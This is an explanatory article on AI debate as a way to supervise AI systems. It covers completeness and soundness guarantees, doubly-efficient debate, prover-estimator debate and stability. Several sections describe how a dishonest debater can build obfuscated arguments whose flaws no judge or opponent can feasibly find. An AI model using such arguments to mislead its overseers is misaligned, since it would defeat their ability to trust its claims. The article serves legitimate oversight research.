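# When a judge can trust the winner of an AI debate: soundness through indistinguishability

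## What a debate guarantee has to state

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge (usually a human) decides who won, and the verdict serves as the training reward for both. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed this method. People can demonstrate some tasks for a system to copy and grade others that they cannot perform themselves, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for the grader to spot. In debate, a second AI system points out these flaws. The first system may reply that an alleged flaw is not real, the second may attack the reply, and so on, until the remaining dispute is small enough for a human to settle.

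Code review is a good running example, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. Suppose an AI system, the prover, has written a change to a program and claims that the change is correct. The change is far too long for the judge to read carefully. A second system, the challenger, claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The prover traces the function on that input, step by step, to show that the value is right. The challenger disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The prover cites the documentation, and the challenger answers that the production servers run a different version of the library, which the judge can check in a minute.

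So the judge checks one fact about one library and then rules on thousands of lines of code. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching Go. An amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end, and a game between two strong players is evidence about the opening move because each would have exploited the other's mistakes. This inference fails when the players are weak. A challenger who overlooks a bug loses to a prover with broken code, and to the judge that debate may look just like an honest win. A guarantee for a debate protocol addresses this problem with a theorem that links success in the debate to the truth under stated conditions.

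### The model in symbols

Theorists model the judge as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a device that answers any question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle is a function O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} that takes a question u, written as n bits, and returns O(u), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its answers to small questions are true by assumption, so the model does not cover a tired, biased or manipulated judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the debaters query O as well. Only the judge's queries use human time, because the debaters' queries stand for a trained model's predictions of what a person would answer.

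A claim becomes a yes-or-no problem. Write x for the input, here the code change together with its specification, and let L(x) = 1 if the correct answer is yes ("the change meets the specification") and L(x) = 0 if it is no. The prover splits x into q subclaims y₁, …, y_q and gives them the answers z₁, …, z_q. A combining rule M then computes the answer to x from the answers to the subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires that if M accepts the split and every zᵢ equals the true answer L(yᵢ), then M(x, y, z) = L(x). M may also reject a split, even a valid one that would be hard to verify, and a debater who offers a rejected split loses immediately. All parties agree on M before the debate begins, but the subclaims appear only as it proceeds.

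For the code change, the natural rule is AND, since the change is correct only if all its parts are. Li and colleagues also give an example with a majority vote, in which a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in a field are sound and support it. A comfortable majority still holds when several subclaims are false, whereas a single false subclaim can change the result of an AND. Some protocols require this tolerance for error, which the papers call stability, and this limits the arguments a prover can use.

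Each subclaim splits again in the same way, for d levels, until the judge can settle each remaining claim by answering a single question. The number q is the width of the decomposition and d is its depth. Suppose the change splits into ten modules, each module into ten functions, each function into ten cases and each case into ten single steps. Then q = 10 and d = 4, and the full tree has qᵈ = 10,000 leaves. A judge who checked everything would answer 10,000 questions, but a debate follows one path down the tree, so the judge answers only the question at the end of it. A computation that runs for T steps splits even more simply, into the claim that the first half ran correctly and the claim that the second half did. That gives width 2 and depth log₂ T, or about twenty levels for a million steps.

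Training turns all this into a game. The trainer draws a question x at random from a distribution μ, the prover announces an answer A(x), and the debaters exchange messages. A scoring procedure V, which may consult the judge, then computes a number between −1 and 1. The prover receives that number and the opponent receives its negative, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. In practice V might be a set of prompts and the software around the debaters, and the available strategies might be all language models of a given size and architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if the prover answers almost all questions from μ correctly at every equilibrium of this game. (An equilibrium is, loosely, a pair of strategies at which neither side can do better by the rules of play, and where one may hope that training settles.)

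### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that a prover with the correct answer can win. Soundness means that an opponent can make a prover with a wrong answer lose, or at least earn less. Neither is useful alone, because a judge could achieve perfect completeness by always siding with the prover, or perfect soundness by never doing so.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defines the guarantee with two probabilities, c and s. The prover argues for yes. If the true answer is yes, the honest prover must win with probability at least c against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing time. If the true answer is no, the honest challenger must limit every prover's probability of winning to at most s, however powerful the prover is. The definition requires c to be above 1/2 and s to be below 1/2. One of the paper's protocols reaches c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and repeating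 the debate widens the gap. A side that wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins the majority of 101 independent debates about 98 per cent of the time.

Some protocols give graded rewards instead of declaring a winner. Completeness then sets a lower bound on an honest prover's expected reward, and soundness sets an upper bound on the reward of a prover who errs. The guarantee is useful only if the honest prover's lower bound is clearly higher than the erring prover's upper bound.

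### Five things to pin down

Two protocols can both be complete and sound and still give a software team very different assurance. Their guarantees can differ in which debater must be able to win, how much computation that debater needs compared with the opponent, which questions the result covers, and with what probability and at which equilibrium it holds.

When a team reviews a code change, it is most important that a challenger with a real bug to expose can win, because a soundness failure puts a bug into production, whereas a completeness failure means rejecting a good change. The two guarantees can have different conditions. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and whose main theorem they corrected in 2026, the prover's opponent is an estimator, who assigns probabilities to the subclaims and lets the prover choose where the debate continues.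 The honest prover's guarantee holds only for stable arguments, but the estimator's guarantee against wrong answers has no such condition. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting correct code, which is the safer error but may be a serious drawback in practice.

Computation matters because a winning strategy can exist in theory that no real system could carry out. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies the opponent cannot refute, so they proposed running both debaters on the same weights. But equal strength does not help if refuting a lie takes far more work than telling it. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by limiting the work the honest side has to do. For a deterministic computation of T steps, it needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. But the debaters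 must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check, which for a large code change means documenting why every piece works. Prover-estimator debate avoids this requirement and measures effort relative to the opponent, giving the estimator a bounded number of calls to the prover's own abilities, plus some bookkeeping.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, while an average-case guarantee holds only on average over questions drawn from μ. If a prover is right on 99 per cent of 10,000 code changes, it is wrong on the other hundred, and there is no way to tell from the guarantee which ones. The guarantee also does not carry over to kinds of changes that μ rarely produces. This can be enough for training, where the aim is for honesty to be rewarded overall. It is much less reassuring to an engineer who has one change to a payment system waiting for approval.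 Prover-estimator debate is sound on average, while Li and colleagues prove their result for each question separately.

Probability enters in two places, the draw of the question and the coin flips inside the debate, and a bound on one doesn't bound the other. The size of the probability also matters. Suppose a challenger doesn't know where the false leaf is and picks one of the q = 10 subclaims at random at each of the d = 4 levels. If only one of the 10,000 leaves is false, the challenger reaches it with probability 1/qᵈ, or one in 10,000. The wrong prover still earns less than a right one would, so a sort of soundness holds. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would need on the order of qᵈ debates to reach the false leaf even once, and by then the judge could have checked every leaf.

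Last, a guarantee has to state its notion of equilibrium. A strategy is dominant if it is the best a debater can do whatever the other debater does. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, anticipating the follower's reply, and the follower observes that strategy and gives its best reply. Let R(s) be the follower's reply to a leader strategy s. The equilibrium is α-approximate if, for every s, the follower could gain at most α by changing its reply from R(s), and if the leader could gain at most α by switching to another strategy, given that the follower replies to each strategy according to R.

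These two concepts differ in which strategy is fixed first. If honest reviewing is dominant and wins, a single reviewing strategy works against every coder, whereas in the leader-follower version the strategy that works may be different for each coder. Prover-estimator debate has this weaker guarantee, with the prover as leader, because its proof constructs the estimator from a prover whose strategy is already fixed. Li and colleagues, whose own protocol makes honesty dominant for both sides, add that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice. Unlike the logical difference, which is beyond dispute, this is an empirical claim in a theoretical paper, but it is plausible because the follower has to adapt whenever the leader changes strategy.

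### The theorem of 2018 and its unlimited debaters

The first guarantee for AI debate looks very strong on most of these counts. Irving and colleagues showed that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the correct answer. Polynomial here means bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

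The proof is short. Replace the human by a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the debate and returns 1 or 0. With no debate at all, H can settle only the problems that it can solve by itself, the class P. If the prover may make one statement, H need only check a proposed solution, and the reach grows to the class NP. Now let a challenger reply. The prover wins if there is a statement s₀ such that H returns 1 for every possible reply s₁. With more turns the condition becomes

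∃s₀ ∀s₁ ∃s₂ … H(x, s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = 1,

where ∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". A textbook theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has this form, with polynomially many turns and a suitable H. Each ∃ is then a move by the prover and each ∀ a move by the challenger. If the formula is true, the prover has a good statement available at every turn whatever the challenger does, and if it is false the challenger has one.

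One example is a debate over how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. The prover states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the challenger names that half. The prover then splits that half in the same way, and after about n rounds only a single number is in dispute. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

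*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later reduced the judge's work further, proving that for problems in this range the judge need inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In its method for logic circuits, for example, the prover writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge then reads the gate's name, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs, which is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

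The second debater is essential here. A classical theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but only if the task has a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) note that the theorem becomes false once the computation may consult a black box, and human judgement is available only as a black box. Competition between the two debaters therefore has to make up for the judge's lack of a precise definition of the task.

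The 2018 theorem covers four of the five points. It holds whichever side is right, on every question, with certainty, and the winning strategy works against any opponent. The difficulty is the fifth point, computation. The paper grants its models "arbitrary computational power", and the proof needs it. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know the true counts to tell which half contains the miscount. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. For 400-bit numbers, the debate lasts only about 400 rounds, but an honest debater needs about 2²⁰⁰ steps to take part, more than any computer will ever perform. The paper acknowledges this limit and calls its complexity results analogies only.

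Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the challenger's task, because finding the false subclaim can be far harder than writing the subclaims. A code reviewer may know from a failed test that a change is broken without knowing which of its 10,000 steps is wrong. A prover can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know contains a flaw that neither can feasibly find.

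## Why ordinary recursive debate gives no guarantee

Obfuscated arguments emerged when a team at OpenAI tested recursive debate with humans in every role in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the set-up. Two debaters with a good understanding of a physics problem argued in front of a judge who lacked it. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

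The first debates, held in free text, did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the judge away from the weak parts of their case. So the team imposed a structure. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and object to each other's claims. The next round deals with a single disputed objection, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

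Short claims are easy to misread, though, and the dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it includes the air, the conclusion would follow, but the displacement does not increase. The debater picked whichever meaning suited the objection. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement. The copy has no access to later objections, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. An AI developer can easily save such a copy, but in a debate between people, a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate has to stand in for it.

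### Repairs that worked, and one problem that remained

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists the other repairs. Online workers often judged carelessly, so the team accepted only people who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The team also changed the scoring. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team therefore scored each debater by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave the outcome and the probability their opponent gave it. With natural logarithms, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses 5.3 points in each of the other two, so it loses points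 on average.

Another rule let the debaters choose where the debate went next, but deducted a small part of their score for each choice. The judge would only have been guessing, and a dishonest debater who could choose freely might have returned to the same side question forever. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), an honest debater who knows of a real mistake can accept the loss, because the debate will reach the mistake and the win will make up for the lost points. A dishonest debater who faces a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake. The rule relies on the debaters' knowledge because the judge lacks it, so it works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

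Barnes found a case where this failed while playing both sides of a debate about water jets from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to support a neat argument that one jet would reach further. In the honest role, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she could not say which step was false. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

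The debaters then learned to build such arguments on purpose. As Barnes and Christiano describe the method, a debater defending an answer picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these two statements in the same way.

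A version in formal logic shows why this hides the flaw so well. Let F be the false claim and A be any statement with a 50 per cent chance of being true. The prover asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails if A is true and the first statement fails if A is false. The prover then supports "A" using a new statement B, which also has a 50 per cent chance of being true, by asserting "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". The prover supports "A implies F" in the same way, using another statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Twenty rounds produce about a million statements, and a debater who suspects any one of them will almost certainly be wrong.

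The evidence that debaters can do this outside logic is limited. Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They publish examples but no win rates, and according to a reply beneath their post, nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment, but had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) cite the same work as a sign that obfuscation emerges naturally and is a likely outcome of training. The Bernoulli case did arise unplanned, but a handful of arguments by people who were looking for weaknesses is weak evidence of how often a trained model would find the trick. The argument from computation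 is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on physics or on human debaters. Irving and others had raised it in theory some years before.

### A composite number that passes for a prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the computational problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The argument is easier to follow with a smaller number. Suppose the prover falsely claims that 10,117, which is 67 × 151, is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here just over 100. So the prover splits the claim into ten subclaims: no number from 2 to 10 divides 10,117, no number from 11 to 20 divides it, and so on up to 100. The combining rule is AND.

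Both debaters can quickly discover that the claim is false. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves remainder 1. For N = 10,117 the remainder is 5,802, so the number is not prime. The calculation takes 13 squarings and a few doublings. But the remainder doesn't show that the false subclaim is the one about 61 to 70. A debater has to look for the factor to learn that.

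Anyone can search for a factor of 10,117. For RSA-2048, the test still takes only about two thousand squarings, but there are more than 10³⁰⁸ numbers below the square root. A challenger who could name the false interval at every level would find the smaller prime factor digit by digit, and would have all of it after about 300 rounds. So playing the debate well means factoring the number, and no known method can factor a number this large on existing computers.

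A challenger who cannot find the false subclaim can only guess. Take a number just below 10¹⁰ with two prime factors, and suppose for the sake of the example that factoring it is out of reach. Its square root is about 100,000, so five rounds of splitting into ten (q = 10, d = 5) lead to a single candidate. The challenger guesses right at every level with probability 1/qᵈ, or one in 100,000. In all the other debates, the judge is asked something like whether 43,112 divides the number, correctly answers no, and declares the prover the winner. The verdict is therefore wrong 99,999 times out of 100,000, even though the judge never makes a mistake. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the lying prover averages 0.99998, while a prover with a true claim and a flawless argument averages 1. That difference is too small to train on.

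Random debates are more likely to expose a wrong conclusion if the argument for it can survive many false steps. Suppose a conclusion holds unless at least 10,000 of its 100,000 leaves are false. If the conclusion is wrong and every leaf is equally likely to be reached, a random path through the tree ends at a false leaf at least one time in ten, so 44 independent debates have at least a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it takes many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

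### Honest arguments with the same shape

A judge could guard against this lie by rejecting any long argument whose steps the challenger cannot assess. That would restore soundness, since the false claim about the prime would lose, but it would also reject honest arguments.

An honest debater might claim that RSA-2048 is composite, citing the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest opponent replies that the proof contains a mistake somewhere but is too long to say where. An honest challenger makes the same complaint about the list of intervals. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, those from the honest proof will all be correct, and almost always so will those from the dishonest argument. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to check a large share of the steps, so debate would not save the judge any work.

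Barnes and Christiano admit that their example is too easy in one respect. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof of a primality test would be far easier to find than a prime factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake would be some evidence that the proof is correct. They don't see a similar solution for the physics questions. When they started to write out two honest arguments in full, there were already around 30 nodes with less than half of each tree expanded. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims were also close together, at most about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. Even that may not be enough, because a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 60 independent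 steps should be only about 55 per cent sure that they are all correct.

Letting the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated may not solve the problem, though a commenter on the post suggested it and the reply agreed that it was the obvious next step. An expert may suspect obfuscation because they have solved many similar problems and sense that one approach makes things messy. That can be a good reason for the expert's suspicion and still be impossible to prove to a layperson in a debate.

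If the judge trusts arguments in which nobody can point to a flaw, it gives up soundness, and if it rejects them, it gives up completeness for every honest argument that is long and fragile. Prover-estimator debate makes the second choice. The judge wouldn't have to choose if an honest challenger could always find the flaw, and one way to ensure this is to forbid the prover from leaving anything out.

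### Doubly-efficient debate

Barnes and Christiano remarked that with enough computing power to check most of the steps, both debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and have a model check them. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues turns a similar idea into a theorem, in which the judge still checks almost nothing. They call it doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater does close to the amount of work needed to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

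In the version for a deterministic judge, who always gives the same answer to the same question, the prover writes out the complete transcript of a T-step computation, including a predicted answer to every question for the judge. The challenger then names one step. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, answers at most one question, and rules for the challenger if the step is wrong.

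An honest challenger finds the step to name by running the computation and comparing its transcript with the prover's. The prover's entry at the first difference cannot follow from the earlier entries, because the two transcripts agree on those. If the transcripts never differ, the prover's answer is correct. Both guarantees therefore hold with certainty (c = 1 and s = 0). The human judge answers one question regardless of T, even for a computation of a million steps.

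Recursive debate can avoid this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for computations that need little memory. The debate keeps halving the computation, and the prover states the full contents of the memory at each halfway point. Nobody can obfuscate here, because the challenger can run either half and see whether it ends as the prover said. These subclaims are easier than the original question, whereas in the factoring example they are far harder.

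Human judges are not deterministic, so a further theorem covers judges who may answer the same question differently each time, with fixed probabilities. At each step the prover states the probability p̂ that the next entry is 1. Each debater then contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the two numbers are added, dropping any whole part. If the result is at most p̂, the next entry is 1. One honest contribution makes the result uniformly random, so neither side can bias it. If the challenger thinks a p̂ is wrong, it stops the debate there. The judge then answers that question many times, and the challenger wins if the share of yes answers is too far from p̂.

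Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review's plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. The prover excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find such a flaw in it. When the challenger objects, human raters judge the study, and the prover wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw.

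Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long computation, so this theorem also assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz. This means that changing the probability of every answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by less than K times δ. The judge then has to give on the order of K² answers, and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. This saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. A fragile argument, such as one whose conclusion needs all of 10,000 judgements to come out yes, can have a K of about 10,000. K² is then 100 million, so the judge would do less work by answering all 10,000 questions directly.

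Even for robust computations, a fixed number of answers can be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires the judge to detect an error of 1 in 600 in a probability, and its sample-size formula gives about 20 million answers. The constants were chosen for the proof, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones. But a team that wanted to run this protocol would first need constants that require far fewer answers.

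Both theorems also depend on a capable opponent who is willing to object. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines when a judge could manage with a single prover. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system can work for every computation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the judge has to check them all. The paper also gives protocols for computations whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change. In one of these, the judge checks on the order of 1/ε answers, or roughly a hundred if ε is 1 per cent, but this version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Spot checks can therefore replace the opponent when an argument is robust in this way, but the prover still has to carry out the whole computation.

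Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to set out the whole argument. In a tree with q = 10 and d = 5, the prover must write down all 100,000 leaves, while debaters in a recursive debate write down only 50 subclaims, ten at each of five levels. This may be acceptable for a contract or a literature review, where the work already consists of steps that a person could check. It is much harder for knowledge that an AI system has picked up from patterns in its training data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that worked throughout training. To justify it step by step, the debater would have to state how well it did on each part of the data, but an efficient learner does not keep that information.

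Barnes and Christiano expect this gap to be wide. They think experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy without a complete human-checkable transcript. Prover-estimator debate is their later attempt to provide such a strategy.

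## Running a prover-estimator debate

In the factoring example, the challenger loses because it has to name the false interval. An estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover must then show where these probabilities are wrong, and whether they are too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the prover cannot do this reliably, so it gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw. (That an estimator can compute suitable probabilities at reasonable cost needs a proof of its own.)

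An honest prover needs protection too, because an estimator could deny everything the prover says. The debate's rewards provide it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised them when they corrected their theorem in July 2026.

### The moves and the payments

The trainer fixes the combining rule M, the depth d and a number ρ ≥ 1 in advance. ρ determines how fragile an argument the prover can safely make, and the ratio r = 1/ρ determines the size of the rewards. The estimator loses whatever the prover receives.

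The prover first announces its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. The estimator replies with p(d), its probability that the true answer is yes. A random number generator that neither debater can influence then draws a bit that equals 1 with probability p(d). If the bit matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a reward of r^(d+1). So if the prover says yes and the estimator gives yes a probability of 70 per cent, the prover has a 70 per cent chance of receiving the reward.

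The rounds then count down from d to 0. Each begins with a current claim and the estimator's probability for it, p(k). In round d, these are the original claim and p(d). Every round except the last has the same six steps:

1. The prover bets on the direction of the estimator's error. A bet of +1 means that p(k) is too low, −1 that it is too high, and 0 that it is about right.
2. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
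3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims' truth values, that is, a probability for every combination of true and false.
4. The generator draws one combination z from this distribution, and M computes from z whether the current claim holds.
5. The prover receives r^k × bet × (M(z) − p(k)).
6. The prover picks the subclaim on which the debate continues. The estimator's probability for it, p(k−1), follows from the distribution in step 3.

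In round 0, the prover bets once more. The current claim concerns a few entries in the prover's complete argument, which nobody has written out. A fresh copy of the prover, with no access to the debate so far, supplies these entries. The judge then rules 1 or 0, and the prover receives bet × (ruling − p(0)). The fresh copy serves much the same purpose as the saved copy in the cross-examinations of Barnes and colleagues. It prevents the prover from tailoring its evidence to the route the debate took, so all the prover's possible answers have to belong to a single argument.

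In the rounds before the judge's, the payments depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the estimator gave the current claim a 30 per cent chance, but the claim comes out true in 80 per cent of draws from its distribution over the subclaims. A prover who bet +1 gains r^k × 0.5 on average, and one who bet −1 loses the same amount. Nobody has to know whether the claim is actually true to compute this payment, so the judge answers only one question in the whole debate.

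The estimator has to give a joint distribution because separate probabilities for the subclaims don't determine the probability of the main claim. Suppose the claim holds when a majority of its three subclaims are true, and each subclaim has a two-thirds chance of being true. If exactly two are always true, with each pair equally likely, the claim is certain to hold. If all three are true half the time and only one is true the other half, with each equally likely to be the one, the claim holds just half the time.

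A joint distribution over q subclaims has 2^q entries, which is 512 for nine subclaims and more than 10²⁹ for 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually treat q as a small constant, so to run the protocol as written, a prover with 99 pieces of evidence would have to organise them into smaller groups.

Only the opening payment depends on the prover's answer. Without it, an honest prover would earn nothing against an honest estimator, since there would be no errors to bet on. The paper's protocol listing omits this payment from the final total, but its completeness and soundness proofs both include it.

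### How fragile an argument may be

An honest prover gains from the estimator's errors, so it has little to gain if the estimator can be badly wrong about a claim while being almost right about every subclaim. Stability limits how wrong the estimator can be about a claim when it is almost right about the subclaims.

Let z be the true values of the q subclaims, and let z′ be random values that someone substitutes for them. The entries of z′ may depend on each other in any way, but each differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The rule M is ρ-stable at this split if, for every ε > 0 and every such distribution of z′,

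P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

In the debate, z′ is the combination that the generator draws from the estimator's distribution. With ρ = 2, an estimator that is at most 5 per cent off on every subclaim can be at most 10 per cent off on the claim. The condition must hold at every split that the debate might reach when the prover argues honestly.

There are infinitely many distributions to consider, but a linear program (a maximisation in which the objective and the constraints are all linear) finds the worst one. Call a set B of subclaims a sensitive block if changing all the values in B at once changes the result of M. Give each sensitive block a weight w(B) ≥ 0. For every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this constraint:

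maximise Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B, subject to Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks containing i, for each subclaim i.

*On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) compares this quantity with ordinary block sensitivity, the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks. The fractional version can be larger. For example, suppose a claim is decided by the majority of three subclaims, all of them true. Every sensitive block contains at least two of the three, so any two blocks overlap and the ordinary block sensitivity is 1. But if each of the three pairs gets weight 1/2, each subclaim has a total weight of exactly 1, and the fractional block sensitivity is 1.5.

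Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the optimum of this program is the smallest ρ for which the split is stable. To see why, take any estimator whose error on each subclaim is at most ε. Let w(B) be the probability that it gets every subclaim in B wrong and every other subclaim right, divided by ε. These weights satisfy the constraint because each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Their total over the sensitive blocks is the probability of a wrong result divided by ε. This total cannot exceed the optimum, so the result is wrong with probability at most the optimum times ε.

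If the estimator uses the best weights, with total F, and gets block B wrong with probability w(B)/F, the result is always wrong, although each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/F. Any ρ smaller than F would wrongly rule out this estimator, so ρ must be at least F. The linear program therefore gives both the value of ρ and a way for the estimator to make the result always wrong while keeping the highest error probability of any subclaim as low as possible.

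The values are easy to check with a companion program, which gives weights to the subclaims instead of the blocks. It requires the subclaims in every sensitive block to have a total weight of at least 1, and it minimizes the sum of all the weights. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the optimum of the block program the fractional packing number and the optimum of the subclaim program the fractional hitting number, and the two are equal by duality. So if valid block weights and valid subclaim weights have the same total, that total is ρ.

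For an AND of nine true subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Weight 1 on each of these nine blocks gives a total of 9. Weight 1 on each subclaim also gives 9, so ρ = 9.

A majority of nine true subclaims fails only if at least five are wrong. There are 126 sets of five, and each subclaim belongs to 70 of them, so each set can have weight 1/70, for a total of 126/70 = 1.8. In the companion program, a weight of 1/5 on each subclaim gives the same total, 9/5 = 1.8.

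If only six of the nine are true, two errors among those six would change the result. There are 15 such pairs, and each true subclaim belongs to five of them. Putting weight 1/5 on each pair therefore gives ρ = 3. Putting weight 1/2 on each of the six true subclaims also totals 3, which confirms this value. In general, if a majority vote has m true subclaims and its result changes once s of them are wrong, then ρ = m/s.

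| Combining rule and true values | Errors that change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| AND of 9, all true | 1 of 9 | 9 |
| Majority of 9, all true | 5 of 9 | 1.8 |
| Majority of 9, 6 true | 2 of the 6 true ones | 3 |
| Majority of 3, all true | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
| Large majority vote, two thirds true | a quarter of the true ones | 4 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 1 of the 50 true ones | 50 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the large vote as their example of a stable claim. Two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the verdict changes only if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong, so the ratio is (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. Rounding lowers the ratio for small votes. With 66 true subclaims out of 99, it is 66/17, or about 3.9. The narrow vote comes from Li and colleagues, whose prover claims that just 50 of 99 papers support a statement. One bad paper among the 50 overturns the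 result, so an opponent must check all 50.

Stability depends on the true values as well as the rule. If exactly one of the nine subclaims in an AND is false, the result changes only if someone gets that subclaim wrong and all the others right, so ρ = 1. The code change uses an AND rule, so an honest "no" is very robust as long as the prover knows which part is broken. An honest "yes" is fragile, so the prover needs a different kind of evidence to support it with a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest good test coverage. The estimator may doubt what any single test proves, but the tests together still make it likely that the code works.

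### A game with three subclaims

Suppose a prover claims that a new function handles refunds correctly and supports this with three test suites. Each subclaim is that one suite covers refunds properly and passes. Everyone has agreed that two good suites are enough, and all three subclaims are true. The depth is d = 1 and ρ = 1.5, so r = 2/3. The opening payment is r² = 4/9. The prover can win or lose up to 2/3 in round 1 and up to 1 in the judge's round.

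The honest prover answers yes. It always bets +1, because every claim it defends is true and the estimator's probability can only be too low. For the judge's round, it picks the subclaim with the lowest probability.

| What the estimator does | Opening | Round 1 | Judge's round | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Denies the claim, then tells the truth about the suites | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
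| Denies the claim and keeps lying as cheaply as it can | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
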